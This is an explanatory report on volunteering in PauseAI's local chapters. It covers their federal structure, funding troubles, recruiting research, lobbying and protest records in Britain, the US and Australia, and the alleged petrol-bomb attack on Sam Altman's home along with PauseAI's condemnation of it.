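# Volunteering in local PauseAI chapters as a way to work on AI safety

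## What are PauseAI's chapters, and how does a local group get started?

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Its members want governments to agree to the halt in an international treaty, so that no country or company has to stop alone. PauseAI Global, the movement's international organisation, asks supporters to sign a statement calling for a halt to the development of these systems "until we know how to build them safely". It dropped the word "temporary" from the statement in September 2025 because some supporters felt the word implied a short pause. National and city groups do most of the movement's work. They hand out flyers, hold protests, write to politicians and ask to meet them.

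Members think the matter is urgent because they believe companies may soon build AI more capable than any human, and that nobody yet knows how to control it. In the sample speech PauseAI Global offers local organisers, the speaker warns that humans could go extinct, that human-level AI may be only a few years away, and that a halt will be harder to win as the systems improve. Some people in the industry share the fear. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described campaigners gathering outside Downing Street in September 2026 after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

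### From a chat server to a federation

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The name came from an open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The institute later became PauseAI's largest single funder. A handful of people attended the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. For some time the organisation was little more than a Discord chat server and a weekly call. Individual volunteers, most with no organising experience, then began handing out flyers or writing to politicians in their own countries. The groups that lasted grew into national chapters with their own calls and servers.

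The movement's size is hard to judge because its published figures measure different things. In September 2025 PauseAI Global reported over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. An undated PauseAI Global tally lists more than 2,000 people on the Discord server and more than 100 volunteers. In June 2026 its leaders said they had built a movement of thousands of supporters and volunteers, with an organised presence in more than 15 countries, on less than $600,000 since 2023. A "presence" may be less than a chapter, so the two country counts are weak evidence of how fast the movement is growing.

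PauseAI UK's estimate of its active membership is more useful to a prospective volunteer. In 2026 the chapter had about 20 people who worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. These numbers are small, even though PauseAI UK is one of the strongest chapters and says London has more PauseAI members than any other city.

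Until late 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people ran PauseAI, with a different subset at each meeting. Maxime Fournes, who had built up the French chapter, then became chief executive, and Meindertsma moved to the board. PauseAI (2026) set out a federal structure in a charter dated 26 March. A small paid team now decides strategy and budget for the whole network. At PauseAI Global, an organising director is responsible for volunteer growth and chapter support and manages the national leaders, while a communications director is responsible for messaging and press relations.

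National chapters decide most other things. They choose their own campaigns, lobby their own governments, look after the local groups in their country and, increasingly, raise their own money. They may add to PauseAI Global's core documents but may not contradict them, and PauseAI Global can withdraw the brand from a chapter that breaks this rule. Local groups are informal, but a new one needs approval from the national lead or the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website.

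PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI Global and finds and trains its own organisers. Holly Elmore leads it from Berkeley, and PauseAI Global's legal page lists it as a California nonprofit registered in January 2024. PauseAI US says it has more than 50 local groups across 25 states. The separation can be easy to miss, because PauseAI Global's history page described PauseAI US as one of the national organisations in its network, and its page on national chapters listed the United States with France and the United Kingdom as places where the group had paid staff.

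In early September 2026, PauseAI Global publicly distanced itself from PauseAI US. Its chief executive told supporters by email that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", and one recipient shared the message in the forum thread *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026). In the email, the chief executive objected to attacks on people's character as a breach of the movement's commitment to nonviolence. Elmore thinks that working for the AI companies is wrong and that critics should say so to the people who work there. The legal position did not change because the two organizations were already separate, and both kept the PauseAI name.

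### The money

Federation also made chapters responsible for their own costs. PauseAI Global had paid all of PauseAI UK's expenses, which are about £100,000 a year, but by 2026 it could promise funding only until the end of June. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the chapter's review of its work, asked whether this left a month to raise £25,000. In June PauseAI Global announced that its own funds would last until October. Soon afterwards it reported a donation that would cover about two more months, and said it would return to being run by volunteers if the rest of the money it needed did not arrive. A director of PauseAI Australia replied that volunteers there would carry on either way.

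Poor fundraising may not have been the only cause of the shortage. A commenter on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* says the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety work, had refused all advocacy groups. PauseAI US raises its money separately. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *PauseAI US* (2026), lists a recommended sum of $200,000, a third of PauseAI Global's stated ceiling for three years of spending.

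The marches continued after both deadlines passed. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that the French chapter had called a march for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one. A week later, about 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Turnout is weak evidence about finances, though, because volunteers can hold a march after the salaries have stopped. The wider field was still short of money at the end of that month, when Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots groups very underfunded and wanted donors to act within weeks. Gates used to run such a group, and the groups themselves wrote most of the entries in that roundup. Anyone who joins a chapter now should probably assume that paid support from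 higher up in the organization may come and go.

### Founding a local group

PauseAI Germany has described how its local groups start, and most of the steps depend on an experienced organiser. The chapter finds a leader among its volunteers or by approaching AI safety circles and local groups of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. A volunteer who supports local groups full time then helps the newcomers plan their first event and advertise it online, and travels to their city to hand out flyers with them. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the national chapter starts tracking it against performance targets. The chapter provides topics and activities for meetings to groups that want them. Other groups try their own ideas, and the chapter repeats the ones that work. If a leader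 has to leave, the chapter takes responsibility for keeping the group going.

A founder in a country without that kind of help can follow PauseAI Global's written guide. The first steps are to open a chat group, post the link on Discord so that the moderators can list it, and find a partner. The founder then picks a goal and sets numerical targets for reaching it, such as ten volunteers or fifty letters to elected representatives. Each recruit talks one-to-one with the organiser and should leave with a role and a next task. The whole group meets for about an hour, between once a week and once a month. Drinks and game nights count as part of the work, on the reasoning that people who like each other keep coming. The job looks much the same in the US, where *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* gives the time commitment as 5 to 10 hours a week.

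Becoming a national chapter takes more. The leaders sign a memorandum with PauseAI Global, fill the posts of national lead and communications lead, and accept a set of monthly targets. PauseAI Global scales the target for new sign-ups to the size of the chapter:

| Active members in the chapter | New sign-ups per month |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 | at least 5 |
| 20 to 50 | at least 10 |
| More than 50 | at least 20 |

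Whatever its size, a chapter also aims to collect 20 signatures for the PauseAI statement, hold a social event and carry out one campaign action each month, and to stage a public protest each quarter. PauseAI Global calls these goals and accepts that not every chapter will meet them every month. If a chapter falls short for three months without explanation, the organising director gets in touch, and the chapter may get help to rebuild or go back to being an informal community. In return for this work, chapters get coaching, posters and flyers, contact details for people in their country who have already signed up, and the chance to apply for small grants. PauseAI Global has put more than €40,000 into these grants. It also set out to raise €21,000 for 2026, enough to pay ten volunteers €175 a month, so that people who could otherwise spare only a few hours at weekends might lead a chapter.

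Much of the training happens at PauseCon, a weekend conference for volunteers. PauseAI UK ran the first one in London in June 2025 on PauseAI Global's behalf. Between 50 and 60 people came, heard speakers from AI safety, practised advocacy and organising, handed out flyers and held a protest. A second followed in Brussels in February 2026, with two days of workshops before a public conference in the European Parliament. An attendee's *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes practising lobbying and hearing local organisers talk about tactics, such as recruiting at festivals, that other attendees planned to copy.

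### Recruiting through friends

PauseAI Global calls its plan for growth "recursive organising". Chapter leads are meant to teach other people to do the work and help the best of them lead their own groups, so that the number of organisers can multiply without a central office hiring each one. The idea has a long history in the American civil rights movement, where Ella Baker practised it. PauseAI Global also claims that people join through someone they trust far more often than through an advertisement or a stranger with a leaflet. It cites several works of social science in support, three of which deal directly with how movements find and develop their members.

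*Social Networks and Social Movements* (Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson, 1980) combined earlier case studies with original research, much of it on religious movements. In almost every case, most recruits had joined through friends, relatives or acquaintances. The exception was the Hare Krishnas, who expected converts to cut their outside ties and so had to recruit among strangers in public places. People joined when they had both a contact inside the movement and few competing commitments, which is a limit for a movement that hopes to enlist working parents.

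*Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (McAdam, 1986) studied the Freedom Summer campaign of 1964, in which volunteers, mostly white students from the North, went to Mississippi to register Black voters at serious risk to their own lives. It compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 239 who were accepted but withdrew. Both groups professed strong belief in the cause, but those who went belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work and had closer ties to other participants. McAdam distinguished this kind of activism from the kind that is safe and takes little effort, and most of what a PauseAI group asks of people is safe. The finding is therefore probably more useful for predicting who will take on a chapter than who will sign a statement.

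Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) is the closest study to PauseAI's situation. Han studied local chapters of two national associations, one environmental and one of doctors, and compared chapters that kept many members active with chapters in similar places that did not. The active chapters asked large numbers of people for quick actions, and also trained some of those people and gave them real responsibility. Weaker chapters relied on a few experts working alone, or only sent out requests. Nobody assigned chapters to a method, so a gifted leader might explain both the method and the result. Still, the study supports PauseAI Germany's approach to new groups better than it supports a target for monthly sign-ups.

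One volunteer's story only partly fits the theory. In January 2026, a software developer who had been listening to podcasts about AI came across a video of a talk from the first PauseCon and joined the Discord server. In February he went to Brussels, where he met people who shared his worry for the first time. In March he quit his job to volunteer full time. He found the movement through a video, but being with other people seems to have turned his interest into commitment. He had no friends in the movement when he joined, so a group that recruits mainly among its members' friends would have missed him.

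Recursive organising is weakest early on, when there are too few organisers for it to work. PauseAI Global acknowledges that some local groups and chapters have ended because one or two people got busy or moved away. It also says that newcomers are arriving faster than the federation as a whole can take them in, though some chapters have room. That claim comes from a fundraising appeal, and it seems at odds with the monthly targets, which reward chapters for attracting more people. Help from an experienced volunteer makes a large difference in the early stage. A co-founder of PauseAI Australia spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and left the first meeting demoralised. New volunteers there now start from sample emails and can bring someone experienced to meetings.

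Some people never get as far as a first meeting. An American who had once volunteered for PauseAI applied to start a local chapter, and only later realised that the application had gone to PauseAI US, a different organisation. More than a month passed without a reply. PauseAI Global's disendorsement then came in September 2026, and the applicant no longer knew which of the two organisations to start a group for. In the meantime, the applicant had listed a coffee meetup on Eventbrite for anyone in the area who was worried about AI.

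## Have the chapters' protests and lobbying changed anything?

PauseAI's organisers recruit so hard because they think many politicians privately accept that advanced AI is dangerous but will do nothing about it until enough voters make acting worthwhile. Their main example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who told them at the Brussels conference in February 2026 that she agreed with their position but needed more public support. PauseAI Global's leaders say politicians hesitate because taking up the issue means opposing an industry that their own government is courting for investment, and because they may look foolish beside colleagues who waited. One good briefing from an expert rarely outweighs those concerns, but six months of letters from voters might.

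PauseAI's leaders borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that politicians notice movements that look worthy, united, numerous and committed. On this view, the letters don't have to be eloquent, because they show that voters care enough to write, and policy groups can make the detailed argument. The leaders accept that a treaty would also need agreement among experts, a workable enforcement scheme and probably some alarming event. They see PauseAI's job as building public pressure and having people ready when the event comes.

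Bricmont's remark is weak evidence for all this, since "Show me public support" can also be a polite way to end a meeting. Slightly better evidence comes from Australia, where a politician's staffer told a new PauseAI Australia volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office, at a time when surveys showed wide public concern. In Tasmania, a single letter from a volunteer got a meeting. If politicians hear so little about AI, a few letters may stand out, though getting a meeting doesn't mean the politician will vote the way the volunteer wants.

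Governments sometimes act without public pressure, as PauseAI Global's leaders acknowledge. They accept that countries agreed to moratoria on human cloning without a mass movement, and they conceded the general point when a critic raised a one-off American ban on Fable, an Anthropic model. They argue more narrowly that a lasting international pause would need organised pressure behind it, because it would hurt a rich industry and frustrate governments that want to lead in AI. They add that if one president imposes a ban overnight, the next can lift it just as quickly.

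### The British record

PauseAI UK's work is the easiest to assess, because its director, Joseph Miller, has answered detailed questions about it in public. Its best-known event is the march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google on 28 February 2026, which it organised with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mainly with the harm AI already does. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. Pull the Plug said 500, but Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* says this figure covered the whole day, including an assembly after the march, and gives an estimate of 300 for the peak. Miller says the crowd was too big to see all at once, so even the lower number is rough. He also says the two groups were about equally represented.

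The marchers wanted the heads of the AI companies to publicly support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow down how quickly they improve their models. Given the dates, the march probably didn't prompt his statement. Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, shows that in the four days before he wrote it, current and former researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that AI might kill everyone or accused the companies of gambling with people's lives.

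There is stronger evidence that the chapter's open letter to Google DeepMind in August 2025 had an effect. The letter accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promises that AI companies made to governments in 2024. Politicians from more than ten parties signed it, 60 by PauseAI Global's count and 63 by PauseAI UK's later count. *TIME* covered the letter and established that the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

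Miller points out the sequence without claiming that the letter caused the change. It might have, because a company that has just been embarrassed in front of 60 politicians has a reason to avoid a repeat. But Google DeepMind may have meant to share the next model anyway, or *TIME*'s reporting may have mattered more than the signatures. How much difference the letter made is unknown. Testimony from someone inside the company or the institute would be much better evidence than the order of events.

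Several of the signatories later spoke in a December 2025 debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed and helped to organise. The debate was in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating chamber, where MPs can discuss a subject but cannot pass a law. The chapter sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted parts of some speeches. When a commenter asked which MPs had used the drafts, Miller named Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam.

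The chapter got furthest with Mohamed, who tabled one of its proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and asked for its advice when he was due to question ministers. One of the chapter's ideas for the bill was a way to notify the AI Security Institute of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. PauseAI UK looked for other MPs to co-sign Mohamed's amendment. Lake did not table an amendment but kept answering the chapter's messages. The chapter did influence one legislator, who probably would not have tabled the amendment without it, but the amendment would need a majority to change the law.

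A smaller event shows why it helps to ask for attendance figures. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* announced an October 2025 showing of a film about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The headline could easily have meant a full room, but Miller later said the audience included two MPs, one Lord and four or five parliamentary staff. Reaching three legislators can still be worth an evening's work, as Mohamed's amendment suggests.

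The British government's tone changed in September 2026. On the day PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing AI (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Her description fits AI researchers better than the protesters. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's campaign within days of the same warnings. PauseAI UK has long expected people to join because AI frightens them, and sees its own job as giving them something useful to do.

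### Congress and the 99–1 vote

PauseAI US lobbies Congress directly. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, met with 16 congressional offices between August and November 2024 and planned to reach more than 50 others over the following six months. He said many of them had never heard the argument that people could lose control of AI. PauseAI US also ran workshops where volunteers wrote to California's legislators about SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. By 2026, a staff member described the group's top priority as getting volunteers across the country to meet with congressional offices in their home districts.

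These counts of meetings and letters measure effort. In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The bill is close to what PauseAI US asks for, but it is unclear whether the group's volunteers had any part in it.

PauseAI Global has pointed to a bigger victory, the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Its newsletter said that "PauseAI volunteers and others" had contacted their senators. The others included 40 state attorneys general and a group of Republican governors, who did not want Washington to take away their states' powers. With that much opposition, PauseAI's volunteers almost certainly did not decide the vote. The margin doesn't rule out that public pressure mattered earlier,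 when the moratorium still had a chance, because senators often join the winning side once they know the result. But nobody has shown that a PauseAI call changed a senator's mind at that stage.

### Experiments with letters, and a study of rain

Researchers have tested grassroots lobbying more directly. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009) describes an experiment with an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace law in New Hampshire. Supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators, who were roughly 20 percentage points more likely than the others to vote the campaign's way. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) describes a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls from constituents raised legislators' support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 percentage points.

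Those are large effects for actions that take very little effort, and they may not hold elsewhere. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents only a few thousand people, while a British MP has more than 70,000 voters and a party that tells MPs how to vote. Smoking and bullying bills also don't face lobbying on the scale of the AI industry's. The wider evidence is mixed. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reported no effect in four field experiments in two state legislatures. The positive results probably apply best when a chapter has a specific bill, an upcoming vote and undecided legislators. They are much weaker evidence for the effect of asking an MP to support a treaty that nobody has drafted.

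Protests are harder to study, because a big crowd may just be a sign that the public already agrees. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013) addresses this by comparing places where it rained with places where it stayed dry on 15 April 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Where it rained was more or less a matter of luck, and the rain kept people at home. The dry places had bigger rallies, and later had more Tea Party activism and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Their representatives in Congress also voted more conservatively. Each extra protester led to between seven and fourteen extra Republican votes.

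At that rate, the London march would have produced 2,100 to 4,200 votes, or about three to six in each of Britain's 650 constituencies. Even this estimate is generous, because the Tea Party had hundreds of rallies on one day, a friendly television network and a major party ready to receive its votes. PauseAI avoids taking sides between parties, and a Briton worried about extinction has no obvious party to switch to. The Tea Party rallies also produced activists who kept working afterwards, which is a more useful finding for a chapter, although a single march in one city might produce very few.

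*When Are Social Protests Effective?* (Shuman et al., 2024), a review of studies with conflicting results, concludes that nonviolent protest is good at mobilising people who already sympathise, while more disruptive protest can sometimes push resistant people to support a change in policy. This suggests that PauseAI's marches, which are peaceful and legal, are better at turning worried people into volunteers than at winning over a hostile minister, which fits PauseAI UK's own account of its purpose. The review covers very different causes, most of them better known than AI safety, and doesn't give a minimum size for an effective protest.

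### From 300 people to a million

PauseAI UK hopes its small protests will grow, and says attendance has doubled about every seven months. It has sketched a possible future in which an AI disaster short of extinction frightens the public, a million people march in Westminster, and the prime minister commits to negotiating a global pause.

If protests kept doubling in size every seven months, growing from 300 people to a million would take 11.7 doublings, or nearly seven years. The starting point may be lower than 300, since about half of the February crowd came with another group. Miller says nobody should treat seven months as a precise figure, and that his point is only that protests are growing faster.

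The later turnouts seem to support the claim. Doubling every seven months from 300 in February would give about 710 people by 21 November 2026. According to Mills, about 1,000 came that day to what PauseAI called its largest rally yet, which implies doubling roughly every five months.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings needed | One million reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people, February 2026 | 7 months | 11.7 | December 2032 |
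| 150 people, PauseAI's half of that march | 7 months | 12.7 | July 2033 |
| 1,000 people, November 2026 | 7 months | 10.0 | September 2032 |
| 1,000 people, November 2026 | 5 months | 10.0 | January 2031 |

There is little evidence for the last row. Mills does not say where the rally was or who counted the crowd, and it took place two months after the September warnings, so the rise could be a single jump. If 20,000 people signed up that month, the minimum for "tens of thousands", the rally's attendance was equal to one-twentieth of that number. On 5 December, a London march led by Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion drew only hundreds of people.

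Miller has also said that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he had put far less work into it, and that attendance always depends on the work spent organising. This is encouraging for volunteers, whose hours seem to matter, but those hours would have to keep growing for the forecast to hold.

The commenter who had asked about the screening tried to put a probability on the million-person march. He gave a 50% chance that the doubling would continue, 10% that a suitable disaster would happen and 10% that the government would respond as hoped. Multiplied together, these give 0.5%. He also noted that steady doubling would bring only about 10,000 people by early 2029, when he thought very powerful AI might arrive, so the disaster would have to make the crowd a hundred times larger.

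Miller replied that the last two factors are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster than before one. He also put the chance of such a disaster at 30%. Multiplying is fine as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the disagreement is about how likely a government would be to act after a disaster. Miller gave no figure for that. If it were 50%, the total would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%, fifteen times the first estimate. Nobody has good evidence for any of these inputs, and changing one of them changes the result a great deal.

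Both totals leave out two other reasons the commenter gave for lowering the estimate. People might march after a disaster whether or not PauseAI existed, and Britain might not be able to bring about a treaty even if its government wanted one. Miller answered the first point by saying that PauseAI would continue in some form without more money, so a donor should ask how much bigger the protests would be with the extra funding. He noted that London has had larger AI protests than any other city since 2023, which might reflect the chapter's work, but admitted that there were "a million confounders".

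PauseAI UK's second scenario needs far fewer people. 10,000 volunteers lobby Parliament, and each MP hears constantly from about 20 constituents who care about AI. Given the chapter's current size, Miller put the chance of this happening before AI transforms society at about 20%. The plan is still ambitious, but it is the better supported of the two because of the experiments on emails and phone calls, and a local group can start with one MP.

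### Outside the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build most of the most powerful AI, but PauseAI Global has no chapter in either country. One potential donor gave this as his main reason for not supporting PauseAI Global. He guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it, but said he had no evidence for the number.

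Volunteers from PauseAI Australia replied that their country has close ties to the United States and trades heavily with China, so it can press both. They also argued that a proposal from a country outside the rivalry would not look like surrender by either side, and suggested Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore as possible sponsors. However, PauseAI Global does not yet have an organised presence in Asia. Britain may have more influence than most countries, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the first international AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in 2023.

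The donor's objection is stronger for donors than for volunteers, because donors can fund groups that lobby Congress, while an Australian teacher cannot become an American constituent. If the teacher's choice is between writing to an Australian politician and writing to nobody, writing to the politician is still worth something, even with a three-to-one penalty. One PauseAI Australia director put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15% when he started, and says recent events have raised it, though nowhere near 50%.

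### The Freeze AI Now walkout

In the United States, people are also protesting without PauseAI. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, launched in August 2026 and called a national walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its 18 listed partners included Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, but no PauseAI organisation. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that within about two months of launching, Irreplaceable had rallies in 50 cities and college campuses. PauseAI US has spent years building about as many local groups.

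KQED counted only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, with signs about data centres' water use and the power of technology companies. A coalition can apparently organise an event in many cities very quickly and still struggle to draw a crowd outside the company it most wants to stop. PauseAI Global's leaders would say that the ties people form in a chapter help with this. They make the same argument about larger organisations that collect far more signatures for similar statements.

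They also argue that a mass movement about AI is coming anyway, and that someone has to keep it focused on catastrophe and an international treaty. The walkout partly weakens that argument, because Irreplaceable's page opens with AI researchers' warnings about human extinction, and PauseAI is no longer the only group protesting with that message. But KQED described the walkout's aim as a pause while the public and Congress set rules, which is a national demand, not an international one. Several of the walkout's partners are also clearly on the American left, and a Republican office may be more willing to listen to constituents from a group that avoids party politics.

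Irreplaceable compares its campaign with the nuclear freeze movement, which brought about a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. PauseAI UK imagines a crowd of that size in Westminster. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to the freeze the marchers demanded, but in 1987 they signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles. Historians still argue about how much credit the marchers deserve for it.

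## Can chapters stay on message, or do they harm the wider cause?

As a movement grows, its leaders have less control over what people say and do in its name. PauseAI Global addresses this mainly through its March 2026 charter. Every chapter adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. A chapter that contradicts them can lose its licence to use the PauseAI name. Every member signs the code of conduct. Local groups pass regional press enquiries to their national team, which passes important ones to PauseAI Global's communications director. PauseAI also bans violence and rejects lawbreaking, including peaceful civil disobedience. PauseAI Global promises to publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence.

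In June 2026, PauseAI Global was still taking over the web domains and social media accounts its chapters use. Until it controls them, a chapter that loses its licence could keep posting to the same followers. PauseAI Global was also setting up a database to log the movement's contacts and their responses. PauseAI gives chapters more responsibility than local groups for the movement's reputation, but a passer-by at a protest can't tell whether a chapter or a local group is running it.

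### Recruits with other grievances

A director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. This is one person's guess, but he has little reason to exaggerate it, because it makes his own movement look unfocused. He says the chapter focuses on extinction when talking to politicians and journalists. When someone brings up data centres, volunteers try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction.

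One person who went on the February march in London complained that a PauseAI representative's speech never mentioned extinction, and had noticed the same gap in campaigns aimed at MPs. They were happy to march beside groups with other worries and were thinking of donating to PauseAI, but thought it was a mistake to leave out the main reason for a pause.

The charter would not have prevented that speech, because leaving out a point doesn't contradict it. PauseAI Global itself talks about giving legislation time to catch up, and does not mention extinction, when it describes the movement at the start of the charter. Its talking points do refer to an "existential or civilisation-scale threat". A founder of PauseAI Australia responded to the complaint informally, by asking a volunteer who attends the federation's international meetings to raise it there.

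PauseAI UK presents AI's risks as one spectrum, from harms people already see to extinction. PauseAI Global's leaders argue in general for a broad appeal, which probably explains much of this. They think the movement has to reach critical mass within two or three years and can't do so by recruiting only people who already fear extinction. They would also rather bring people with other worries towards a pause than leave them to a group focused on jobs or copyright. A parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction can both support a halt to developing more powerful systems.

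Coalitions become harder to maintain when PauseAI and its partners want different laws. One critic of these coalitions points out that restricting image generators would do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Stricter copyright rules might make things worse, because large AI companies can pay for licences while independent safety researchers rely on free data. PauseAI's supporters reply that the coalition is still demanding a pause. That answer works for a march with one agreed slogan, but a chapter that lobbies on particular bills will sometimes have to refuse to support laws its partners want.

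Organisers can also overestimate how far a coalition changes people's minds. PauseAI Global wrote that people who came to the assembly after the London march because of AI's current harms had decided on their own to support a pause. The attendee who complained about the speech was there and disagrees. People sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and someone combined the lists at the end. Extinction was on the final list because people who already feared it had raised it, and the organisers had agreed before the march to demand a pause.

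### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, about two weeks after the date on the charter, an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. He had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents described in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). Prosecutors say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

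He pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026), and he also faces federal charges. On 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). That hearing decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, so the charges were still allegations at that stage. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors had earlier complained that the defence blacked out most of a doctor's report.

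Some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said he had joined the organisation's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in PauseAI and never came to an event. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as usually happens after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them. Fortune quoted one of his messages from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

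PauseAI's statement also refers to "the actions of a lone individual". That was less certain two months later, when police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call may have been innocent, and nothing about it suggests PauseAI was involved.

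Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks activists bear some responsibility. She told Fortune that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. Her example was a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US urges activists to understand how little time may be left. Weiss-Blatt accepts that Elmore never advocates violence.

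Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune that people too easily confuse groups that want to destroy technology with groups that want to regulate or pause it. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warns that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment. The Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who opposed new machinery, turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

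Lubrano's distinction doesn't fully answer Weiss-Blatt, because a peaceful group can still frighten an unstable person. One case can't show how often that happens. The suspect might have got the idea of extinction from a podcast or from AI researchers. If his lawyer is right, illness may explain more than anything he read or heard.

PauseAI replies that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. The suspect doesn't fit this argument well, because he had found the movement two years before the attack. But he posted fewer than three messages every two months and never met anyone at an event, so he had little contact with members who could have urged restraint. Groups that meet in person may be better at restraining people, though volunteers can't be expected to recognise everyone who is dangerous.

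### Stop AI and the effect of radical groups

PauseAI had already expelled people over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to use civil disobedience, and Elmore says she "kicked them out". In 2024 they founded Stop AI, whose members have protested outside AI companies' offices. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Fortune reported that he had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders in a dispute in which he suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

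The Altman suspect had also joined Stop AI's online forum. The group says he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, was told it would, and stopped posting. Moderators at both organisations had dealt with him before the attack, but they could only warn him or remove him from a website.

Expelling the founders kept PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking intact, but it didn't stop outsiders from confusing the groups. In one online discussion, a commenter blamed PauseAI for protesters who had interrupted a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and called him a murderer. The commenter later learned from a friend that the protesters were from Stop AI. Elmore replied that Stop AI had basically stolen PauseAI's name.

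This confusion matters because radical groups can sometimes help moderate ones. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group using radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison, although its description had not changed. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

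In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting London's orbital motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation. The researchers did not control who heard about the protest, so something else might explain the link.

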